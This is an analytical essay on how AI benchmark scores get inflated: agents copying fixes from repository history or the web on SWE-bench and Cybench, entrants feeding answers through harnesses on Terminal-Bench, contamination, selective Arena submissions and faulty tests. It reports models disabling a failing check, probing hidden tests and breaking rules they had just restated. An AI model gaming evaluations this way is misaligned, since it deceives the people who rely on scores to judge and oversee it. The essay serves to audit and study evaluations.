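In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a Kaggle contest to predict from a pet's listing how quickly it would be adopted. A team called BestPetting won $10,000 with a score of 0.912 out of 1. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that nine months later Benjamin Minixhofer found answers for the test pets in BestPetting's code. Minixhofer, who had come sixth while still at school, was helping the site put the winning entries to use. The team had probably scraped the answers from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my itself.

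The team had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding in layers of functions with ordinary names. Minixhofer calculated that without the answers the entry would have scored 0.43 and come about 100th. Kaggle's private leaderboard doesn't protect against entrants who get the answers from somewhere else.

Vice also reports that the team used a hidden answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result. This seems inconsistent with the scores. Correct answers for a tenth of the pets should raise the score by roughly a tenth of the gap between 0.43 and 1, to about 0.49. Either the proportion or one of the scores is probably wrong.

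Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it considered mainly responsible. He apologised and said he had done it for ranking points rather than money.

Minixhofer found the answers because he had to make the code work on a real website. Several people had volunteered to do this, but as far as he knew, he was the only one who kept at it. The rules required winners to put their code under an open-source licence but did not require them to publish it, so few other people could have inspected it. He argued that Kaggle should make winners publish their code.

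### Solutions in the bug report

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real software problems. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects. Each starts from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. The model gets the issue and the project's code, and must produce a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and the patch passes if all the tests succeed.

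*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the successful patches of SWE-agent with GPT-4, which led the leaderboard at the time. The published results listed 286 successes, or 12.47% of the tasks, and the researchers confirmed from the logs that 251 of them had passed all tests. Three of the researchers independently compared those patches with the developers' fixes.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
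|---|---|---|
| Solution given in the issue or the comments on it | 82 | 32.67% |
| Patch wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated place, but the tests passed it | 78 | 31.08% |
| Correct | 91 | 36.25% |

*SWE-Bench+* gives two different corrected scores, 3.97% in the abstract and 5.49% in the body. The first is the 91 correct patches divided by 2,294. The second is the original 286 patches minus the 160 suspicious ones, divided by the same total. The lower figure is the consistent one because the higher one still counts 35 successes that the logs did not confirm.

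Treating the 82 patches in the first row as failures is harsh. Aleithan and colleagues call these cases cheating, but people who report a bug often suggest a repair, and a programmer would be foolish to ignore it. The comparison also can't show whether the model would have found the repair on its own. Whether the suggestions belong in the test depends on the claim, as with the hurdles in the horse photographs. Using them is part of dealing with a project's incoming reports, but they must be removed to support a claim that the model can work out repairs itself.

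The researchers also collected newer issues that did not contain solutions, and the same system solved only 0.55% of them. Some of that drop may be due to harder issues, since the two collections share no tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. It had the same problem to the same extent, with solutions in the task text for 37 of the system's 112 successful patches. The checkers had been asked whether each task was solvable, so a task that included its solution could pass.

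### Fixes from the repository's future

A code repository stores every version of a program. For each task, SWE-bench supplies the repository as it stood before the fix. In September 2025 a researcher at Meta reported that this copy could still contain the later history, where agents could read the fix. Someone outside the project had pointed this out less than two months earlier.

Some users defended the agents because programmers also consult a project's history. But a programmer fixing a bug can only consult past versions, not a future version that shows how somebody else fixed it.

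The maintainers called it an ordinary software bug. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They had also read many transcripts, but said only recent models had begun to use the loophole, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. One of them said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. But the team had made only a quick preliminary search by then and had no automatic way to check old transcripts, so this was closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

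The guess is reasonably accurate for the models of that time. In December 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results of a search of its own transcripts. A language model picked out suspicious runs, and people confirmed the cases that CAISI reported. OpenAI's o3 fetched a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes in the history but never at the fix. CAISI warned that its tool may have missed cases.

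The leak had a much larger effect on the score of IQuest-Coder, a programming model. Its published score of 81.4% fell to 76.2% after correction.

### Looking up fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

The leak turned up again in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI has since abandoned both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve, which sells coding data to AI developers, reported the leak in May 2026. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites Datacurve's finding that Claude Opus had taken the fix from the repository's history in 18% to 25% of its passes. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, Datacurve then had to retract scores on its own new benchmark, DeepSWE, because its testers had let a model reach the answers in the same way.

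A month later, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools and a coding model called Composer, published a more detailed audit. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent saw each problem and everything the model did, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs.

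Most of this copying was from the public web. The model found the fix there in 57% of all the runs, usually reproducing it almost word for word, and found it in the repository's history in 9%. The 9% is lower than Datacurve's figure, which counted only runs that passed. A model that can find a fix online may also have less need to search the history.

Some agents seem to have realised that a fix existed. In a task from another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug reported in 2019 because the test machine had a newer version of the program. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

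Cursor then used a stricter harness to prevent models from finding the answers. It removed the repository's history until scoring and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply the software components programs need. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

If 63% of the successes behind the 87.1% score involved a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 points. Blocking the answers lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have produced a working fix anyway for roughly three quarters of the tasks where it copied one. This estimate is rough because the stricter harness also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, and couldn't remove fixes the model had memorized during training.

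The loss of 14 points still matters when comparing models, because some lost more than others. Jain gives scores for 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows five of them, with their ranks among the 18.

| SWE-bench Multilingual | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% (1st) | 82.0% (1st) |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% (3rd) | 80.5% (3rd) |
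| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% (9th) | 71.6% (18th) |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% (10th) | 75.2% (11th) |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% (15th) | 76.1% (8th) |

Without the answers, the winner stayed the same, but its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. Cursor's own model dropped from the middle of the list to the bottom, which makes the study more credible, since a company has little to gain from publishing that result. But Cursor has an interest in the general conclusion, because it runs a benchmark built from private code and recommends that approach.

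SWE-bench's maintainers had by then removed the future history from their own files. Jain notes that Cursor's copies predated that fix, so a leak can survive in the copies people use even after the original has been fixed. The size of the gap also depended on the instructions. Models told to keep working without stopping made more attempts to copy.

Some evidence supports the maintainers' suspicion that training encourages this behaviour. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged in its technical report on GLM-5.2 that the model had learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added a filter and a second model as judge to suppress this, but the behaviour persisted on the unmodified SWE-Bench Pro.

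### Answers supplied by the entrant

In the SWE-bench cases, the agents found answers that the benchmark's makers had left accessible. Entrants can also give their agents the answers, particularly on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Each leaderboard entry there combines a language model with software the entrant has built around it, and the organisers don't control what that software passes to the model.

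OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, joined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard on 7 March 2026 and was first within a week. Monk Z (2026) exposed it on 13 March in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*. Monk Z had developed a rival agent that had twice led the leaderboard, and used that agent to examine recent entries "as a fun exercise". OpenBlock had deleted the relevant software, but an archived copy survived.

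The software contained recordings of successful runs on 48 of the benchmark's tasks, made between 24 February and 6 March. It also contained eight guides to particular kinds of task, some with working code. When a recording existed, the software instructed the model to read it first and adapt the solution. The software then waited a random time before finishing, so that a run that took seconds would appear to have taken minutes.

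Monk Z points out that much of this would have been acceptable if done openly. Developers record runs to find where an agent goes wrong, and many give their agents written guides. The waiting is much harder to explain innocently, because its only benefit to the agent was to make copied runs look normal.

Terminal-Bench removed OB-1, and OpenBlock publicly apologised. The organisers describe the solutions as encrypted, but Monk Z found that the recordings were in readable files and that only the setting that selected them was disguised. OB-1 had already broken the rules of the benchmark's first version by changing the time limits. OpenBlock said it had not known this was forbidden, and resubmitted.

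In April Stein, Brown and colleagues reported in *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, known as the Meerkat study, that the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were receiving answers through their harness. The organisers' rulings cover two more agents:

- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded the folder of tests for each task when it set up the agent. QuantFlow said this was left over by accident from the way it had adapted its own testing code. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
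- ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organisers changed the score for those runs to zero and did not remove the entry.

Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when entrants alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about specific tasks, and reward hacking when an agent finds a loophole for itself. ForgeCode is hard to classify because the organisers list it as cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking. That penalty seems fair if the developers never told the agent to look for solutions, and the organisers do not say that the developers did. Pilot is hard to classify because a folder of tests helps an agent equally whether someone uploaded it deliberately or by accident, and an inspector can establish that the folder was there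 much more easily than why someone uploaded it.

Under the new rules, entrants must submit transcripts for all passing runs, and a judge agent will check them for reward hacking. The organisers promised to publish the judge so that entrants could run it before submitting, and to let them challenge its findings. The check should work well on agents that look up solutions, but less well against entrants who want to deceive, because they supply the transcripts themselves.

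### Three estimates for one benchmark

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In each, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or analyse files, to find a secret string called the flag. After a competition, participants often explain online how they solved the puzzles, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the method or the flag. Three audits counted how often agents did this.

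| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2025) | 4 passes using a solution found online | All runs | About 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues (2026) | 16 passes by cheating | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues (2026) | 78 passes with signs of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |

The shares have different denominators, so they exaggerate the gap between the first audit and the last. Kouremetis and colleagues, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models once on each of 23 tasks, or 506 runs. Their 78 suspicious passes are 15.4% of those runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's share. The difference is elevenfold when only passes are counted, as Stein and colleagues did.

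Differences between the models explain some of this. All four of CAISI's cases came from o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest models it tested, while Dreadnode tested models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tools also differed. CAISI's agents reached the web through general programming commands, while Dreadnode's had a search tool. In its first set of runs, Dreadnode also gave no instruction against looking up answers, whereas other evaluations may include one by default.

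Another reason is that the two groups used different definitions. Stein and colleagues counted passes in which the agent had found a published solution or overwritten the tests. Dreadnode counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent found nothing useful, and any attempt to find the flag in the test system itself. Its 37.1% is therefore the share of passes in which the model tried to get the answer improperly, and not all of those passes depended on the attempt.

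CAISI's tool also found agents trying to guess the flag from clues in the puzzle. All 14 models it lists did this on at least one task, and some did it in most of their runs, but no guess succeeded. If CAISI had counted these attempts as cheating, it would have reported a very high rate.

### How hard the auditors looked

More thorough searches tend to find more, and Dreadnode's had four stages. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each of the 1,518 transcripts in the study. A simple program then searched them for telltale patterns. Where the program found something the model had not, the model reassessed the transcript. Finally, a person settled the remaining cases.

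Kouremetis and colleagues added the later stages after reading several hundred transcripts themselves. They had noticed that the language model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The program made the opposite mistake and treated a command to read the flag file as a sign of cheating even when it was part of a genuine attack on the target, which is the intended way to solve the puzzle. The researchers did not independently measure the accuracy of the whole procedure, so its error rate is unknown.

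Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026 when it searched for security incidents in cybersecurity tests, though the concern was harm to others rather than inflated scores. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed some relevant transcripts, and when it scanned those in August it found a fourth. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. This is cleaner evidence of the effect of search effort than the comparison between the Cybench audits, in which the models, tools and definitions also changed.

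Reading transcripts can also reveal flaws other than copying. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability and produce a specified effect on a server. CAISI found that several models produced the effect without exploiting that vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, made a server unresponsive by flooding it with data. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests for five tasks with changes that would not have solved the problem. In one task, it disabled the check that was reporting an error.

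### What the models could do without cheating

Dreadnode also ran the Cybench tasks with two other instructions. One told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution. The other listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instruction | Passed | Passed without signs of cheating | Cheating among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
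| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Warning of automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap in the first row, between 41.5% and 26.1%, to cheating, and recommend reporting the lower figure as the true measure of ability. But the models passed considerably more tasks without cheating once they were told not to cheat, so their ability lies somewhere between the two figures. About 35% fits the other two rows better, and would put the inflation closer to 7 points.

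The difference is even greater for some individual models. With no instruction, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two cleanly, which the researchers describe as a fivefold inflation. With the milder instruction, it passed eleven, nine cleanly. They estimate that chance can move a model's result by about four tasks in either direction, so the rise from two to nine is probably real. An evaluator who gave no instruction and just deleted the suspicious passes would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was very weak at these puzzles.

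The smaller differences may also be due to chance. In a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats* on the company's website, Kouremetis (2026) reports that four models cheated more when told not to. The full paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise, which is the safer reading with only one run per task.

With the severe warning, runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs with attempts to find the flag in the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not made such attempts before did so after the warning. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

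## Memorised answers, selected entries and faulty tests in language model rankings

A model that has memorised the fix for a bug doesn't need to look it up, so its transcript may show only ordinary work. The transcript also doesn't show whether a company tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score, or whether the grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. To find such flaws, people have had to write new questions, search training data, count private entries, or examine the tests.

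### A newly written twin of a mathematics benchmark

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for contamination using GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems that they wrote and kept private. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that relies only on arithmetic ability should score about the same on both.

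To match the difficulty of GSM8k, the writers looked at three of its problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. They used no language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality check. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

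The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy in almost every version and size, as did many little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or no accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's exact wording tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. But the correlation was loose (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), so something else probably contributed.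 For example, developers could raise a model's score by training it on imitations of GSM8k, without showing it the test itself.

A model whose score doesn't drop on new questions may still have seen the test, because memorised answers add little when the model can solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. If they are right, memorisation distorts a ranking most when the questions are hard for the models, as they are on any benchmark that still separates the best ones.

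### Naming the file without seeing the code

A matching second version of SWE-bench Verified is much harder to write, because its tasks come from the history of real software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) used a partial-input baseline instead. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best at this on SWE-bench Verified.

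| Accuracy of o3 in naming the file | All issues | Issues that mention no file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from two other popular projects | 52% | 46% |

A good programmer who knows how the scikit-learn library arranges its code could sometimes guess the file, for example by looking for a problem with ridge regression in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. But that knowledge should help about as much with newer issues from the same project, and o3 did 17 points worse on those. The comparison is imperfect because newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when OpenAI trained the model. The last row is weaker evidence, because the researchers took the earliest issues they could find in those two projects, and the files may have moved since.

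In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted a function from a file and asked models to write the corrected version. They measured the share of five-token runs (tokens are words or pieces of words) that exactly matched the programmers' code. The highest share was 35% on SWE-bench Verified and 18% on newer issues from the same projects. Both experiments suggest that models remember these tasks, but neither measures how many tasks a model passes only because it remembers them.

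OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recite it. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task word for word in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code, and Gemini 3 Flash recited material when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorised.

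### Reworded GPQA questions in published training data

In July 2026 outsiders found reworded benchmark questions in the training data of Soofi S, a language model for German and English. They could check for contamination because the German consortium that had just released the model had also published much of its training data. Soofi S had the highest average scores in both languages among fully open models. The questions came from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, and included those from its widely used Diamond subset. They appeared in English and in machine-translated German.

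Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the second-phase training data. It was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from the training parts of 25 benchmarks, and other developers use similar material. But GPQA has no training part. Its makers published all the questions as one set, which Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected data by that label. It had made the same mistake with three other benchmarks, though the consortium had not reported scores on those.

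The consortium had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing wrong. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose steadily from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Droste and colleagues conclude that nobody could have told this slow inflation from real progress by watching the scores.

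Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, might have raised suspicion. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond. On similar tests the two models were almost level, at 75.9% and 74.8% on the MMLU part and 51.4% and 51.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Some of the 9.6-point lead may be genuine, since the models learned from different data, but a large lead on one science test and almost none on similar tests is a good reason to search the training data.

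The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. According to The Decoder, their ranking did not change. The consortium now checks every benchmark against a list of genuine training parts, which addresses the cause of the mistake. It also searches its training data for runs of words that appear in test questions. That search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, because rewording and translation break up such runs.

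### The best of several equal entries

A company can also gain a few points by choosing among scores after it has seen them. Suppose it has two equally good versions of a model, both with a true score of 1200, and the test measures each one either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. There are four equally likely outcomes, and in three of them at least one version scores 1210. If the company publishes only the better score, it can expect

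$$\tfrac34\times1210+\tfrac14\times1190=1205.$$

It has gained 5 points without improving the model. Real measurement errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve. If $\mu$ is the true score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error, the expected best of $n$ equal entries is

$$E[\text{best}]=\mu+c_n\sigma,\qquad c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of $x$. With $\sigma=10$, which means a 95% margin of about 20 points either way, the results are as follows.

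| Equal entries tested | $c_n$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1222 |

The first few extra entries add the most, and the total gain is proportional to $\sigma$. This is one reason years of reuse did so little damage to ImageNet, which has large test sets. On a leaderboard with few votes per model and many models close together, 20 points can move a model several places.

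### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The operators calculate scores from the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale,

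$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}},$$

so a model with a lead of 20 points should win about 53% of its contests with the other.

Some companies tested several versions of a model in private before choosing one to publish. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, then made one public in second place. Singh and colleagues also entered models from the AI company Cohere. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

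LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is only noise. This is right, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the higher score.

The operators have a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it with an assumed spread of scores, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, although the best of 20 should on average beat the best of 10. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives a similar gain of about 14 points for the best of 50, since $\sigma$ is about 6 points with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models. The advantage also shrinks after release. Another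 3,000 new votes should halve it if the old votes stay in the total.

These estimates assume that the versions are equally good. When they differ, the company learns which one voters prefer, which gives it a lasting advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit if the goal is to please Chatbot Arena voters, but readers often take the ranking as a measure of general ability.

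Companies with many entries also collect more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate more than doubled on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena questions. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The experiment suggests that the data are useful for training, but not how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

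LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues had found no academic laboratory doing so. LMArena promised to state the policy more explicitly. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it also promised to mark the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

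### Llama 4 Maverick and the style of answers

When Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

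The operators already knew that style affected votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) they adjusted the scores for the length of answers and for formatting, such as headings and lists, and the ranking changed. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ measure the style of the two answers, then

$$\log_{10}\frac{\Pr(A\text{ wins})}{\Pr(B\text{ wins})}=\frac{s_A-s_B}{400}+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B).$$

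The votes determine both the scores and $\gamma$, the influence of style. If a model wins mainly because its answers are long, the $\gamma$ term accounts for those wins and the model's score falls. The adjustment can be too large, since a long answer may also be more thorough.

Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, so these seem to explain a small part of its advantage over the standard version. Friendliness and emoji may explain more, and the operators later extended their method to both in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The fall to 32nd place exaggerates the gap between the two versions, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

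Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Using a different model from the one on offer would be enough to explain the Maverick result. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, no single model earned all the scores that Meta advertised. He may have known this only second-hand, since he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama.

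### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, partly because models had memorised answers and many of the tests were still faulty.

For its new audit, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI found material issues in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

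- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a detail that the description did not mention. In one, they looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests also checked for something the model had not been asked to do. In one, the programmers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
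- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate, given in *SWE-bench Verified*, of a 5% to 10% error rate. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so the small gains of the previous six months may have reflected the limits of the benchmark more than those of the models.

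The choice of sample also determined what kind of fault the engineers could find. The 138 were likely to include tests that reject right answers, because those make a model fail, and to leave out tests that accept wrong answers, because those let it pass. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues had examined only patches that passed, so they could find only tests that were too lenient. Neither sample could show how common the two faults were relative to each other.

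Graders can also mark a right answer wrong because of its form. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it did, its overall index for Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, but the index for Maverick rose only from 49 to 50, as The Decoder reports. The Soofi S developers found a larger effect in their own test harness, which cut off a model's answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model had finished its reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, Soofi S's score rose from 9.8% to 79.4% after Droste and colleagues removed the cut-off at blank lines and allowed longer answers.

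### How faulty tests change a ranking

Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of the tasks on a benchmark. A share $r$ of the tasks have tests that reject right answers, and a share $w$ have tests that accept anything. The model may still pass a share $m$ of the first group because it remembers what the tests require. If the faults are unrelated to difficulty, its score is

$$s=(1-r-w)\,a+w+rm.$$

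If $r=0.15$, $w=0.10$ and the model has memorised no answers, a strong model that can solve 90% of the tasks scores 77.5%, while a weak one that can solve 30% scores 32.5%. The faults lower the strong model's score because it has more right answers that the tests might reject, and raise the weak model's score because it has more wrong answers that the tests might accept. This may be another reason why Aleithan and colleagues, who studied a system that solved about an eighth of the tasks, mostly found inflation.

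Memorisation can then change the ranking, because overly strict tests, which should lower every model's score, give an advantage to a model that has seen the answers. A model that can solve only 85% of the tasks, but has memorised the answers to half of those with overly strict tests, scores 81.3% and overtakes the model that can solve 90%. OpenAI found signs of such memorisation in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, so the model was apparently recalling the real change.

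### The retraction of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It had checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But a benchmark can have faulty tests even if models have not memorised its answers. OpenAI examined the tests later, and it retracted the recommendation in July 2026.

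OpenAI chose the sample differently for the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

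Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages refer to all the public tasks. They may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed. They could also be too high if the engineers were inclined to find fault with tasks they knew a filter had flagged. To limit this, OpenAI had them form their own opinion before seeing its analysis.

The filter didn't select only failures, so the audit could also find tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents and the researcher considered it the main fault in only 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two groups. The true share matters for anyone trying to correct the scores, because these tests raise scores, while most of the other faults lower them.

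The best scores are hard to reconcile with the audit unless models had some other help. If the 9.4% is right, about a quarter of the tasks were broken in ways that should usually make a correct solution fail, which would limit scores to about 75%. Yet the best models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Perhaps models could still pass some of those tasks by guessing correctly what the tests checked for. They may also have memorised the fixes or read them in the repository's history. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April included a note about evidence of memorisation next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

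Other researchers could settle part of this by rescoring the models on only the sound tasks. They would first have to repeat the audit because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish which tasks it found broken.

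## How long discovery took

Monk Z exposed OB-1 within a week after it appeared on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, while the tag on the horse photographs went unreported for more than eight years. Comparing such cases requires a rule about which dates to use.

### Four dates

A complete case has four dates:

- $R$, the release of the benchmark
- $W$, the winning result
- $E$, the first public evidence of the flaw, including blog posts and issue reports as well as papers
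- $C$, the correction of the benchmark, or the withdrawal of the benchmark or result

The difference $E-R$ is how long anyone who looked could have found a flaw in the benchmark. $E-W$ is how long people had no public reason to doubt a particular winning score. $C-E$ is how long the people in charge took to act on the evidence.

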